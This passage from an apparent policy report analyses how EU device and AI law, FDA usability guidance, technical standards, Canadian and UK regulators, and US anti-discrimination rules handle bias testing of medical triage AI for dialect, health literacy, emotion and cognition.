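The conditions are strict. The maker must show that it could not correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data. It must protect the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A maker that can have messages rewritten in dialect would struggle to show that it needs data on patients' ethnic origin. It would have a stronger case for using data on patients' dementia, because simulated patients have so far imitated dementia poorly. But since other parties may not access the data, the maker could find it difficult to hire an outside firm to label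 the recordings.

### Applying the two laws together

MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from June 2025, is the main official guide to applying both laws. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which brings together national device regulators, published it jointly with the board that coordinates the AI Act. The guide is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of either law.

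The two laws apply side by side. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that the AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR, and that a maker can use a single quality system, technical file and conformity assessment for both laws if they fully cover both sets of requirements. A single test on dialect speakers could therefore serve as evidence for the MDR's requirement 22 and for Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act. Because both laws apply, a maker cannot use its MDR certificate as proof that it has examined its data for bias.

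The AI Act also gives notified bodies more power over testing. Under the 2024 text, a notified body that is not satisfied with a maker's tests can ask for more, and can carry out adequate tests itself. Sending a chatbot a few hundred reworded messages would be one of the cheaper tests.

The dates in MDCG 2025-6 are now out of date, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for devices by a year.

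| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside product laws are due |
| 2 August 2027 | Original start of the high-risk duties for devices, and now the deadline for Commission decisions limiting overlapping duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
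| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The European Parliament and Council said the rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. The harmonised standards that would make "sufficiently representative" measurable are a separate subject.

The duties may apply earlier to some triage tools because Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among the sensitive uses. A tool that ranks callers for an emergency service seems to fit that description, so its maker could face the duties in December 2027 even if the tool is also a medical device. Under the Omnibus, such a product should follow the device law's assessment procedure, but the text does not expressly state which start date applies.

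The Commission could also reduce the AI Act's duties. By August 2027, it must specify where it will limit them because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 9 is an obvious candidate because the MDR has similar rules on risk management. Article 10 is a less likely one because the MDR has no comparable duty to examine training data for bias.

Systems put on the market before August 2028 are also exempt from the high-risk duties until their makers significantly change the design. A maker could therefore sell a symptom checker for years without producing accuracy figures by group. The exemption may be hard to keep for generative products, whose makers often replace the underlying model, but the Omnibus does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

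### The proposed MDR revision

A larger change is still under negotiation. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of the MDR that would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists product laws. The act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but almost none of them apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft. For Section B products, lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the product's own law.

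Articles 9, 10, 13 and 15 would then stop applying directly to most medical AI. Any requirement to test for bias would depend on what lawmakers added to the MDR, and when. The Omnibus made the same change for machinery, but it required the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law in time for August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, supports the change for devices and wants lawmakers to set a timeline for adding AI requirements to the MDR. Without one, there could be a period when neither law requires makers to examine their data for bias.

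CPME (2026), which represents European national medical associations, wants lawmakers to drop the move because it would stop safeguards on bias, human oversight and robustness from applying to medical AI. The association argues that the AI Act already lets makers combine the paperwork for the two laws. This is a strong reply to the complaint about duplication, but a weaker one to the complaint that companies must follow two sets of changing rules.

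According to MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, Parliament wanted to put all AI requirements for devices into device law during the Omnibus negotiations, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep parallel duties. The Council's position prevailed, and devices stayed in Section A.

The outcome may be different this time. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that in early December 2026 the committee approved a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, objected that the position would mean fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act. On 8 December the Council adopted its own position, which TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* also criticised for lowering safety requirements for AI. Some of the association's members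 are notified bodies paid for these checks, so it has an interest in the result, but its criticism still suggests that the Council has softened its earlier stance.

In June the Council of the EU (2026) reported that Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. The two institutions would then have to agree on a single text. Until they do, devices remain in Section A and the August 2028 date still applies.

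Even if the move goes ahead, the AI Act might still cover emergency triage tools through Annex III, because the exemption is for systems that are high-risk under product law. Reducing independent checks could matter just as much. A product that no longer needed a notified body would lose an outside reviewer who might ask about dialect, and it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act's main test for devices.

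### A symptom checker sold in Germany and Austria

Suppose a company sells an app in Germany and Austria. Adults type in new symptoms, and the app tells them whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. The app's maker uses another company's language model and puts the app in class IIa.

A woman in Graz writes that her *Fuß* is swollen and sore. In standard German the word means "foot", which suggests a sprain. In Austria and southern Germany, many people use it for the whole leg, and one swollen leg can be a sign of a blood clot. A man in Bremen writes that he hit his head and takes "something for the blood". That could be a blood-pressure tablet or a blood thinner, and a blood thinner would make the injury much more dangerous.

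The company can't exclude these users simply by stating that the app is for people who write standard German and know the names of their medicines. The MDR requires makers to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. If the company sells the app in Austria, it can foresee that people will write in Austrian German. A notified body could also object that an app aimed at the general public shouldn't be limited to people who know the names of their medicines.

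The table shows what the technical file would need to contain, with entries that a careful maker might write.

| Part of the file | Applies | Dialect | Low health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and population | Now | Adults in both countries, including those who use regional words | Adults with no medical knowledge |
| Risk analysis | Now | App reads *Fuß* as foot and misses a clot | App doesn't find out that the patient takes a blood thinner |
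| Software validation | Now | Results on messages with Austrian and southern German usage | Results on messages without drug names or medical terms |
| Instructions | Now | Any remaining difficulty with regional words | Short sentences, tested on the intended readers |
| Data description | August 2028 | Origin of the test messages and any regions missing from them | How the maker identified low-literacy messages |
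| Accuracy by group | August 2028 | Separate figure for each country or dialect area | Separate figure for patients with low literacy |

The law does not require every detail in these entries. Today the file must define the population, analyse foreseeable risks and contain validation results from actual or simulated use, but the MDR does not require a separate figure for Austrian usage. From August 2028, Annex IV of the AI Act will require the file to report accuracy for specific groups, but the company could report results by age and sex and leave out dialect unless the notified body objected. A small company may also supply this information in simplified form.

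Suppose the company runs the test on 300 emergencies, each written in three ways. The app recognises 288 (96%) in standard German, 270 (90%) in Austrian German and 249 (83%) in plain language without medical terms. The pooled result is 807 out of 900, or just under 90%, and the MDR does not explicitly ban reporting only that figure. Neither the MDR nor the AI Act sets a minimum recognition rate for any group or a maximum gap between groups.

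The MDR is much stricter once the risk analysis includes the gap. The maker must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk balance, and it must try safer design before relying on warnings. A safer design is easy to find here. The app could ask the woman whether she means her foot or her whole leg, and ask the man to read out the name on the packet. A notified body could reject a warning about regional words in the instructions when one extra question would solve the problem.

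The duty to fix a known problem is therefore stronger than the duty to look for it, which gives a cynical manufacturer a reason not to run the test. The risk analysis is the best counter to this, because it must cover foreseeable risks as well as known ones. A notified body that had read about *Fuß* could require the test, and the manufacturer would then have to deal with the result.

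## Does usability testing already cover literacy, emotion and cognition?

The FDA's guidance on usability testing comes closer to naming the four traits than any rule described so far. It gives a reviewer good grounds to ask whether frightened, confused or less literate patients can use a product. But usability tests are designed to find users' mistakes, not cases where the model wrongly answers a clear message in dialect.

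### What the FDA's list of user characteristics includes

Usability engineering, which Americans call human factors engineering, means designing products around what people can and can't do. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) lists 14 personal characteristics that affect whether someone can operate a device. The list covers dialect, literacy, emotional state and cognition to different degrees.

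| Trait | Wording in the list | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | "Literacy and language skills" | Poor. It covers people using a second language, but speaking a dialect is not a lack of skill |
| Health literacy | "Level of education and health literacy relative to the medical condition involved" | Names it |
| Emotional register | "Mental and emotional state" | Names the emotion, though not how a patient expresses it |
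| Cognitive state | "Cognitive abilities, including memory" | Names it |

The guidance recommends that makers evaluate these characteristics in every intended user group and account for them in the design. It also recommends testing on US residents, partly because language differences between countries can change how people understand a label. It does not mention language differences within the United States.

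On August 3, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance with a new final version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the agency's table of changes has three entries: updated definitions, a revised documentation section, and the removal of a sample report outline. The list of user characteristics is not among them. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the agency's core expectations as unchanged.

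### From user profile to validation test

The main international standard, IEC 62366-1, sets out a similar process. Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62366?* lists nine activities. The first is a "use specification" that includes profiles of the intended users, covering their assumed training and physical or cognitive capability. For a symptom checker, a profile might describe an adult with no medical training who reads slowly, may be frightened and may have mild memory loss.

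The maker then divides the use of the device into tasks and works out what could go wrong at each one. The FDA's example is a blood glucose meter, with seven tasks that run from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the reading. For an app that assesses chest pain, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Task | Possible mistake by the user | Trait that makes it more likely |
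|---|---|---|
| Describe the symptoms | Forgets to say when the pain began | Cognitive state |
| Answer a follow-up question | Doesn't know what "radiating" pain means and answers no | Health literacy |
| Read the advice | Panics and stops after the first line | Emotional register |
| Decide what to do | Takes "emergent evaluation" to mean a routine check-up | Health literacy |

A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care. All four of these tasks would be critical.

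Makers run formative tests on unfinished versions to find problems while they are still easy to fix. Participants may think aloud, and employees can take part, although they may be more capable than real users. The usability validation described earlier comes at the end and covers every critical task under realistic conditions. Participants may not think aloud during validation, and they should get no training if real users would get none.

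Usability testers watch participants, ask open questions to check what they understood, and interview them afterwards. Interviews can't replace observation, because people may not notice their own mistakes. Since testers don't rely on interviews alone, the method is well suited to patients who hide their confusion.

Under the guidance, if participants make serious mistakes, the maker has to show that a change works, or that reducing the mistakes further is impractical and the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A promise of clearer instructions or a fix in the next version isn't enough.

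Appendix D of the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices directs makers to this process if their product has a critical task; otherwise, they may choose another method. The appendix focuses on whether all intended users can find, understand and apply the information a device gives them. It warns that AI output is harder to interpret when users have little training or must act urgently, and both are true of the woman with chest pressure. It also covers any potential risk from misinterpretation, not only serious harm. Usability testing therefore deals fairly well with replies that the patient cannot use, one of the two failures described at the start.

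### Whose mistake is it?

Usability testing arguably also covers the other failure, in which the software misreads the patient. The use-related hazards in the FDA guidance include those that arise when people use a device in ways the maker "could have anticipated but did not consider". Writing "sugar" for diabetes fits that description. According to its publisher, IEC (2015), the process in IEC 62366-1 covers risks from correct use as well as from use errors.

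The definition of "use error" weakens this argument. The 2016 guidance defines a use error as something the user does, or fails to do, that differs from what the manufacturer expected. It must also produce a result the user didn't expect, be capable of causing harm, and not be "caused solely by device failure". Neither consultancy mentions a change to this definition in the August revision.

Suppose the woman types "I got sugar, too" and the app rates her message as routine. If the maker expected everyone to write "diabetes", her normal way of speaking could count as a use error, and the maker would have to address it. If the maker expected dialect, she used the app correctly and only the model failed, so the definition of use error would not cover her case.

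The test could also miss the problem. Makers decide in advance what counts as success on each task. For this app, success might mean that the participant enters the symptoms, reads the advice and follows it. If the app wrongly tells her to stay at home and she does, she would pass. She may also have no complaints in the interview, because she doesn't know the advice was wrong. To catch the error, the tester would have to score the app's advice against the correct answer for each scenario.

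Another weakness of simulated tests is that the participants are not ill, so someone has to tell them what to report. A card that reads "You have chest pressure and type 2 diabetes" also gives them the standard wording, and a participant who would normally call diabetes "sugar" may copy the card. Testers could avoid this by using pictures or by asking people to describe an illness they have had.

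Fear is harder to reproduce in a simulated test. The guidance suggests adding realistic conditions such as distractions and dim lighting, but these do not make a volunteer fear that she is dying. The FDA recommends testing in actual use where simulation is inadequate, though such a study may need an investigational device exemption, the agency's permission to study an unapproved device on people.

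### When the patient is not the user

The 2016 guidance defines a user as a person who "interacts with (i.e., operates or handles) the device". Many patients whose words are entered into clinical AI do not operate or handle it themselves.

| Situation | User | Whose literacy, emotion and cognition the test covers |
|---|---|---|
| A patient types into a symptom checker | The patient | The patient's |
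| A daughter types for her mother, who has dementia | The daughter | The daughter's |
| A nurse pastes a patient's message into a triage tool | The nurse | The nurse's |
| Diagnostic software listens to a consultation | The clinician | The clinician's |

The maker of the listening software could run its validation test on doctors alone and still follow the guidance, even if the software fails on slurred speech. A patient doesn't operate or handle software that listens to her, though she arguably "interacts" with it.

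A usability test could still show whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes. A tester could give nurses a summary that reads "reports eating sugar" alongside the woman's original message, and count how many notice the discrepancy. The guidance recommends including rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, so a reviewer could ask for a scenario with an actor playing a patient with aphasia. That would test how well the clinician handles the software's errors, not how often the software makes them.

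### What 15 users can reveal

The FDA recommends testing at least 15 participants from each distinct user population. Populations are distinct if their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with the device, and the guidance lists "education or literacy level" as one characteristic to focus on. A reviewer could therefore ask a maker to test at least 15 people with low health literacy as a separate group. But a maker could treat all adults as one population and include only a few people with low health literacy among its 15.

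The guidance bases the number 15 on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. In each of 100 samples of 15 people, participants found at least 90% of the software's known problems, and the average was 97%. The FDA acknowledges that no formula gives the right number of participants for a particular device, because some users are much more likely than others to run into a given problem. This difficulty applies to differences in literacy and cognition.

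If a failure affects a share *p* of users, a test with *n* users has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of showing it at least once. If the failure affects 10% of users, a test with 15 users has about a 79% chance of showing it (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

| People in the test who are at risk of the failure | Share of them who fail | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 users | 10% | 79% |
| All 15 users | 2% | 26% |
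| 3 users with low literacy, out of 15 | 20% | 49% |
| 15 users with low literacy, as their own group | 20% | 96% |

These figures assume that each person fails independently and that the tester notices each failure. Testing low-literacy users as their own group roughly doubles the chance of finding a problem that affects one in five of them. A single failure can be enough, because the purpose is to find and fix its cause, not to measure how often it happens.

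For the same reason, these tests can't establish that a product works equally well for different groups. Suppose two of 15 low-literacy users fail and none of 15 other users do. If literacy made no difference, both failures would still be in the low-literacy group about one time in four. A test with no failures is not very reassuring either, since about one in 20 tests with 15 users would miss a problem that affects 18% of users. Measuring a model's accuracy takes far more cases.

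### What the FDA could ask for without a new law

Makers don't have to follow the human factors guidance, but they are bound by the FDA's quality regulation. It incorporates the standard ISO 13485, under which makers must include usability requirements suited to the intended use when they design a device. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July town hall, FDA staff explained that no type of device is automatically exempt from human factors work or automatically subject to it. Makers use their own procedures to decide when to run a validation test.

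A separate guidance from May 2026, the subject of that town hall, covers how much of this work makers should submit to the FDA before a product goes on sale. If a new device has critical tasks, the maker considers how complex the interface is, whether similar interfaces have a history of safe use, and whether existing safeguards are adequate. It then submits either full validation results or an explanation of why they aren't needed. A triage chatbot should need full results, because patients can type anything into it and few similar products have a record of safe use. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) quotes a footnote recommending that even makers that submit less keep their human factors records.

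Updates could become a loophole. In one of the FDA's examples, a company improves the algorithm in its software for detecting gut lesions without changing the interface, so it needs to submit only a short statement and summary. A chatbot's maker might claim the same treatment after replacing the language model. A reviewer could reasonably refuse, because under the 2016 guidance the interface includes all the information a device transmits, and a new model will word its replies differently.

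Under the existing texts, a reviewer could ask the maker of a patient-facing triage chatbot to:

- Describe the literacy, cognitive abilities and likely emotional state of the intended users
- Test at least 15 people with low health literacy as a separate group, and 15 with mild cognitive impairment if the product is meant for them
- Have participants describe symptoms in their own words
- Record whether the chatbot's advice was correct, as well as whether participants followed it

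The guidance does not explicitly ask makers to test with participants' own words or to check whether the advice is correct, but doing both would add little to the cost of a test they were already running. Makers could also keep the participants' messages and rerun them whenever they changed the model.

The grades below apply to testing whether people can use the device. None of these texts specifically recommends measuring the model's accuracy across the four traits.

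| Text | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FDA human factors guidance | Recommends it without binding force | Names literacy, cognition and emotional state, but reaches dialect only through "language skills" |
| IEC 62366-1 | Recommends it without binding force | User profiles include training and cognitive capability, and reach the other traits only by implication |
| Appendix D of the 2025 draft | Recommends it without binding force | All intended users should be able to understand and apply the output |
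| ISO 13485, through the FDA's quality regulation | Covers it only by a general duty | Usability requirements must suit the intended use |

Reviewers would have much less basis for requesting accuracy figures for each dialect, or tests on patients who speak only to a clinician. A maker can also choose not to accommodate people with functional limitations, such as poor memory, as long as the label clearly states which abilities users need.

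## Do technical standards, other regulators or anti-discrimination law require it?

None of them explicitly requires makers to test across the four traits. Technical standards let makers choose which groups of patients to compare, and regulators in Canada and the UK mostly make recommendations. US anti-discrimination law covers some accents and many cognitive disabilities, but it binds hospitals and insurers, not makers. A federal disclosure rule that helps hospitals comply with that law ends on December 28, 2026.

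### Standards on risk and bias

The standard device makers are most likely to follow is ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard on risk management. The EU has cited the European version as a harmonised standard, and the FDA recognises the standard too. It requires makers to define the intended use, list foreseeable hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and reduce any risk they consider unacceptable. A triage tool's list of hazards could sensibly include the software reading "sugar" as food, but the maker has to identify that hazard itself.

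The standard doesn't require a separate risk estimate for each group of patients. The triage tool in the earlier example missed 5% of heart attacks overall but 23% among dialect speakers. Its maker could use the 5% figure in the risk analysis and judge the risk acceptable without assessing dialect speakers separately.

AAMI TIR34971 (2023), a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, makes that shortcut harder to defend. It warns about selection bias, where the data leave out part of the intended population. A test set written entirely in standard English would be a clear example. But the guide is advisory and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. ISO has been preparing an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2.

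ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), a technical report on bias in AI, describes several ways to measure differences between groups. The choice of measure matters, as this invented example shows.

| | 1,000 callers using standard English | 1,000 callers using dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Having a heart attack | 100 | 100 |
| Heart attacks the tool catches | 97 | 77 |
| False alarms | 103 | 123 |
| Total sent an ambulance | 200 | 200 |

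The tool meets a fairness measure called demographic parity because it sends an ambulance to 20% of each group. But the share of real cases it catches is 20 percentage points lower for dialect speakers. Equality of opportunity, the measure that compares those shares, is the better one for triage. The technical report explains both measures, but it sets no maximum gap and is not binding.

BS 30440 (2023), a British standard for validating healthcare AI, is more demanding because an auditor can check a product against it. Its criteria include whether the product's outcomes are equitable. Makers don't have to comply unless a buyer requires it. An auditor could also accept results by age, sex and ethnicity as evidence of equity, without any by dialect, literacy, emotional state or cognition.

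### The standards for the AI Act

European standards could eventually matter more than any of these, because they are meant to turn the AI Act's general wording into requirements a notified body can check. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing them. Separate drafts cover bias (prEN 18283) and dataset quality (prEN 18284), the subjects of the act's Article 10.

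These standards have to work for recruitment software and credit scoring as well as medical devices, so they are unlikely to list patient traits. They are more likely to set out how a maker should identify the groups its product might affect and justify its choice. That could help dialect speakers, since a maker would have to explain why it left them out. But it could also hurt them, because a maker that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply, and a notified body would find it harder to ask for a dialect test that the standard does not mention.

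### Principles and voluntary frameworks

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the FDA, Health Canada, the MHRA and the EU, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on a 2021 version in which the American, Canadian and British regulators called for data that represent the intended patients and for tests that consider important subgroups and confounding factors. Its examples of patient characteristics were age, gender, sex, race and ethnicity. The principles have no legal force, though they probably influence what reviewers ask for.

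One voluntary American framework mentions dialect. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The supplement lists worse performance in some languages as a risk and suggests that developers look for input features, including dialect, that may act as proxies for a demographic group. It also suggests testing a model with counterfactual prompts, which change one detail and compare the answers. A paired rewording test does this by changing the patient's wording.

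The supplement is voluntary and covers all generative AI, so it has nothing specific on triage. Its future is also uncertain. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework.

The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, writes for both buyers and makers of clinical AI. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. The guidance recommends that hospitals assess AI tools for risk and bias, including whether a tool suits the patients they serve. A hospital in rural Alabama could therefore ask a vendor how its chatbot handles Southern speech, but the vendor would not be required to find out.

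*Health Equity in the Era of Large Language Models* (Tierney, Reed and colleagues, 2025) compares eight regulations and guidelines relevant to language models in US health care, including an earlier guide from the coalition. Their shared recommendations include diverse training data and access for patients with limited English. None of these recommendations specifically concerns dialect, health literacy, emotional register or cognitive state, even though the paper identifies nonstandard English and speech disabilities as weak points. The comparison was current to January 19, 2025, the day before President Trump revoked one of the eight, the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

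*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for researchers who publish tests of medical language models. Under three of the subitems, researchers should describe their data, such as its languages and countries of origin, report whether they processed and checked it in a similar way across relevant socio-demographic groups, and discuss fairness.

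A study could satisfy the checklist's language item with the single word "English". The checklist covers what researchers report, not how they test, and a company that never publishes its results has no reason to use it. It would be fairly easy to improve, though, because Gallifant and colleagues designed it as a living document. The public can comment and an expert panel meets every three months, so someone could propose adding dialect or literacy without waiting years for a new edition.

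### Canada and the UK

In its February 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices, Health Canada asks makers to consider how results might differ between groups of patients. The guidance refers to "SGBA Plus", a government method of analysis that covers sex and gender as well as factors such as ethnicity, age and disability. Disability includes many of the conditions that affect cognitive state, and ethnicity overlaps with dialect. The guidance isn't binding, but Health Canada can attach conditions to a device's licence, so it could require more evidence from a particular maker.

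Canada's binding rules on language apply to labels. Information for users must be in terms they can easily understand, and must generally be in both English and French if the device is sold to the public. A chatbot could meet both requirements and still misinterpret a message in Acadian French.

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, is still working out how to regulate this kind of software. Its AI Airlock programme lets makers and officials test ways of producing evidence for products that don't fit existing rules well. The second round included a system that writes clinical notes. The programme could produce a good method for testing AI scribes on different accents, but it doesn't create duties for other makers. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises on a new framework and was due to make recommendations in 2026.

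NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes has more immediate force because it directs hospitals and suppliers to two compulsory safety standards. DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require a log of hazards and a written case that the product is safe. A scribe could obviously mishear a patient with a strong Glaswegian accent, so leaving that hazard out of the log would be hard to justify. Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy for any accent, but a scribe's maker has a binding safety duty in England even if the product isn't a medical device.

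### Which patients US anti-discrimination law protects

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health programs that receive federal money from discriminating on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Communication style is not one of these grounds, so a patient has to show that the way she talks is connected to one of them.

Anti-discrimination law usually covers language through national origin. The current regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), defines national origin to include the "linguistic characteristics of a national origin group". That wording fits a Nigerian accent or Mexican Spanish well. It probably doesn't cover a regional American dialect, such as a Southern one, because the South is not a country or a world region. The law covers cognition through disability, which means an impairment that substantially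 limits a major life activity.

| Patient | Likely protected ground |
|---|---|
| Mandarin speaker with limited English | National origin |
| Fluent English speaker with a Nigerian accent | National origin |
| Speaker of African American English | Race, arguably |
| White Southerner who calls diabetes "sugar" | None |
| Patient who doesn't know medical words | None, unless limited English or a disability is the reason |
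| Patient who is frightened or plays down pain | None, unless the emotion is part of a disability such as severe depression |
| Patient with dementia or aphasia | Disability |
| Patient who is drunk | Usually none |

The law therefore protects only some of the people who might have trouble with a triage tool, even if the tool makes the same mistake with all of them. A hospital could in theory comply by fixing the tool for Nigerian accents but not Southern ones.

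### What hospitals have to do about their software

*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits hospitals and others bound by Section 1557 from discriminating through their use of these tools. It covers any tool, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions, including decision support that Congress exempted from FDA review.

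Section 1557 generally does not bind the makers of clinical AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* gives hospitals, health care providers and insurers as examples of those the law does bind. A maker could be covered if it received federal health funding, such as a research grant, or ran a clinic that billed Medicare. But the law would not protect the woman with chest pressure if she downloaded a symptom checker from a company with no such funding.

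Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This wording suits older algorithms, such as a kidney function formula that includes the patient's race, better than it suits chatbots that read free text. A patient's grammar may reveal where she comes from, but a hospital could argue that the text doesn't "measure" her national origin and that it therefore has no duty to investigate the chatbot. The general prohibition on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital might not discover that the chatbot was discriminating.

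The regulation also requires a qualified human translator to review a hospital's machine translations when accuracy is essential or the material contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". "Bearing down on my chest" is non-literal, and accuracy is essential in triage, so a tool that translates a Spanish speaker's message before assessing it seems to need human review. Waiting for that review would make automated triage much slower. However, a language model can read and reply in Spanish without producing a translation, so its maker could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

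The same regulation is unusually clear about emotional register. It requires qualified interpreters and translators to preserve the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of what the patient said or wrote. This requirement applies to people, and would cover the human reviewer of a machine translation. No equivalent applies to a model that summarises the woman's account in English and drops her "it's probably nothing".

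Disability law also sets technical requirements for the websites and apps of organisations that receive federal health funding. In May 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) postponed the compliance deadline by a year, to May 2027 for organisations with 15 or more employees and May 2028 for smaller ones, according to Alston & Bird's *Health Care Week in Review May 8, 2026* (2026). The requirements come from level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, but the criterion on reading level belongs to the stricter level AAA, so an app can comply and still use phrases that patients may not understand, such as "emergent evaluation".

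### Is the rule still in force and enforced?

The regulation's duties on decision support software still appear to be in force. The decision support section was in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations checked in February 2026, and in July the eCFR still listed its compliance date. Publication in the code doesn't prove that a clause is enforceable. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity (McDermott, *Healthcare Regulatory Check-Up Newsletter*, 2025), but the gender identity clause was still in the online code nine months later. The case did not concern decision support tools, though, and under the regulation its other parts survive if a court invalidates one.

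Enforcement is much less certain. HHS's Office for Civil Rights can require a hospital to take remedial action, but it doesn't appear to have published any case about a clinical tool that misunderstood how patients talk. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", meaning practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. A complaint that a triage tool works badly for people with Nigerian accents would usually be a disparate impact complaint, because most such failures are unintentional.

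Disability law gives patients with dementia or aphasia stronger protection. It requires hospitals to communicate effectively with them and make reasonable changes for them, and a hospital can break these duties without meaning to discriminate. A patient with aphasia could ask to speak to a nurse instead of an automated phone line, which would help the patient but leave the software untested.

Hospitals with 15 or more employees must also have a grievance procedure and keep records of discrimination complaints for at least three years. A hospital could search those records for complaints about software that misunderstood patients, but they would not include complaints from people who never realised the software had got something wrong.

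### The health IT rule that ends in December

A rule that HHS (2023) announced as the first of its kind required software developers to disclose how their predictive tools were built, so that hospitals could check them for bias more easily. It applied to developers of federally certified electronic health record software, which hospitals need for certain Medicare programs. From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with its software had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, a set often called a model card. These included the intended patients, training data, known risks and validation results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

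Several of the 31 items concerned fairness. Developers had to describe how they tried to make the tool's output fair and report a measure of fairness on test data. They also had to say whether the tool used characteristics such as race, language or health status as inputs, and how well the training data represented patients with respect to those characteristics. Health status included mental or cognitive status in the federal data standard that the rule relied on. Language meant the patient's preferred language, so it did not cover dialect.

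This came closer to naming the four traits than any other binding US text described so far, but it was still a weak test requirement. The description of the training data had to cover only the characteristics that the tool used as inputs. If a tool read patients' messages but had no separate field for language or cognition, its description could therefore omit both. The rule also didn't specify which groups the fairness measure should compare.

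The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs HHS's health IT certification program, proposed removing the model card as part of a larger set of cuts. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the proposal would have eliminated 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revised seven. The final rule, HTI-5, eliminates only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). ONC therefore dropped many of its proposed cuts but kept the removal of the model card. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

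ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. When it made the proposal, it also cited a lack of public evidence that the disclosures had improved care, Healthcare Dive reported. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians treating a patient. That is a good answer to the point about clinicians, but it doesn't show that the cards improved care.

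ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But the FDA doesn't review much of the decision support built into health records, as Nonalgorithmic points out. And the nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to identify tools that use protected characteristics as inputs, which they could do using the model card. After December 28, hospitals will have the same duty but will need to get that information through their vendor contracts. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital, whose patients may be more likely to speak a regional dialect, has less bargaining power.

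### How these texts grade

As with the FDA's draft guidance, a voluntary text gets "recommends" if its general wording covers the traits, even without naming them. The table lists any differences in grade between traits.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Nobody directly, but most makers do | Recommends it without binding force | Foreseeable hazards to the intended patients |
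| AAMI TIR34971 | Nobody | Recommends it without binding force | Warns about data that leave patients out |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Nobody | Recommends it without binding force | Offers measures for comparing any groups |
| BS 30440 | Makers that seek certification | Recommends it without binding force | Equitable outcomes |
| European standards for the AI Act | Nobody directly, but following a cited one gives a presumption of conformity | No grade | Legal effect depends on citation in the Official Journal |
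| International regulators' principles | Nobody | Recommends it without binding force | Representative data and important subgroups |
| NIST framework and supplement | Nobody | Recommends it without binding force | Names dialect, as a possible proxy for a group |
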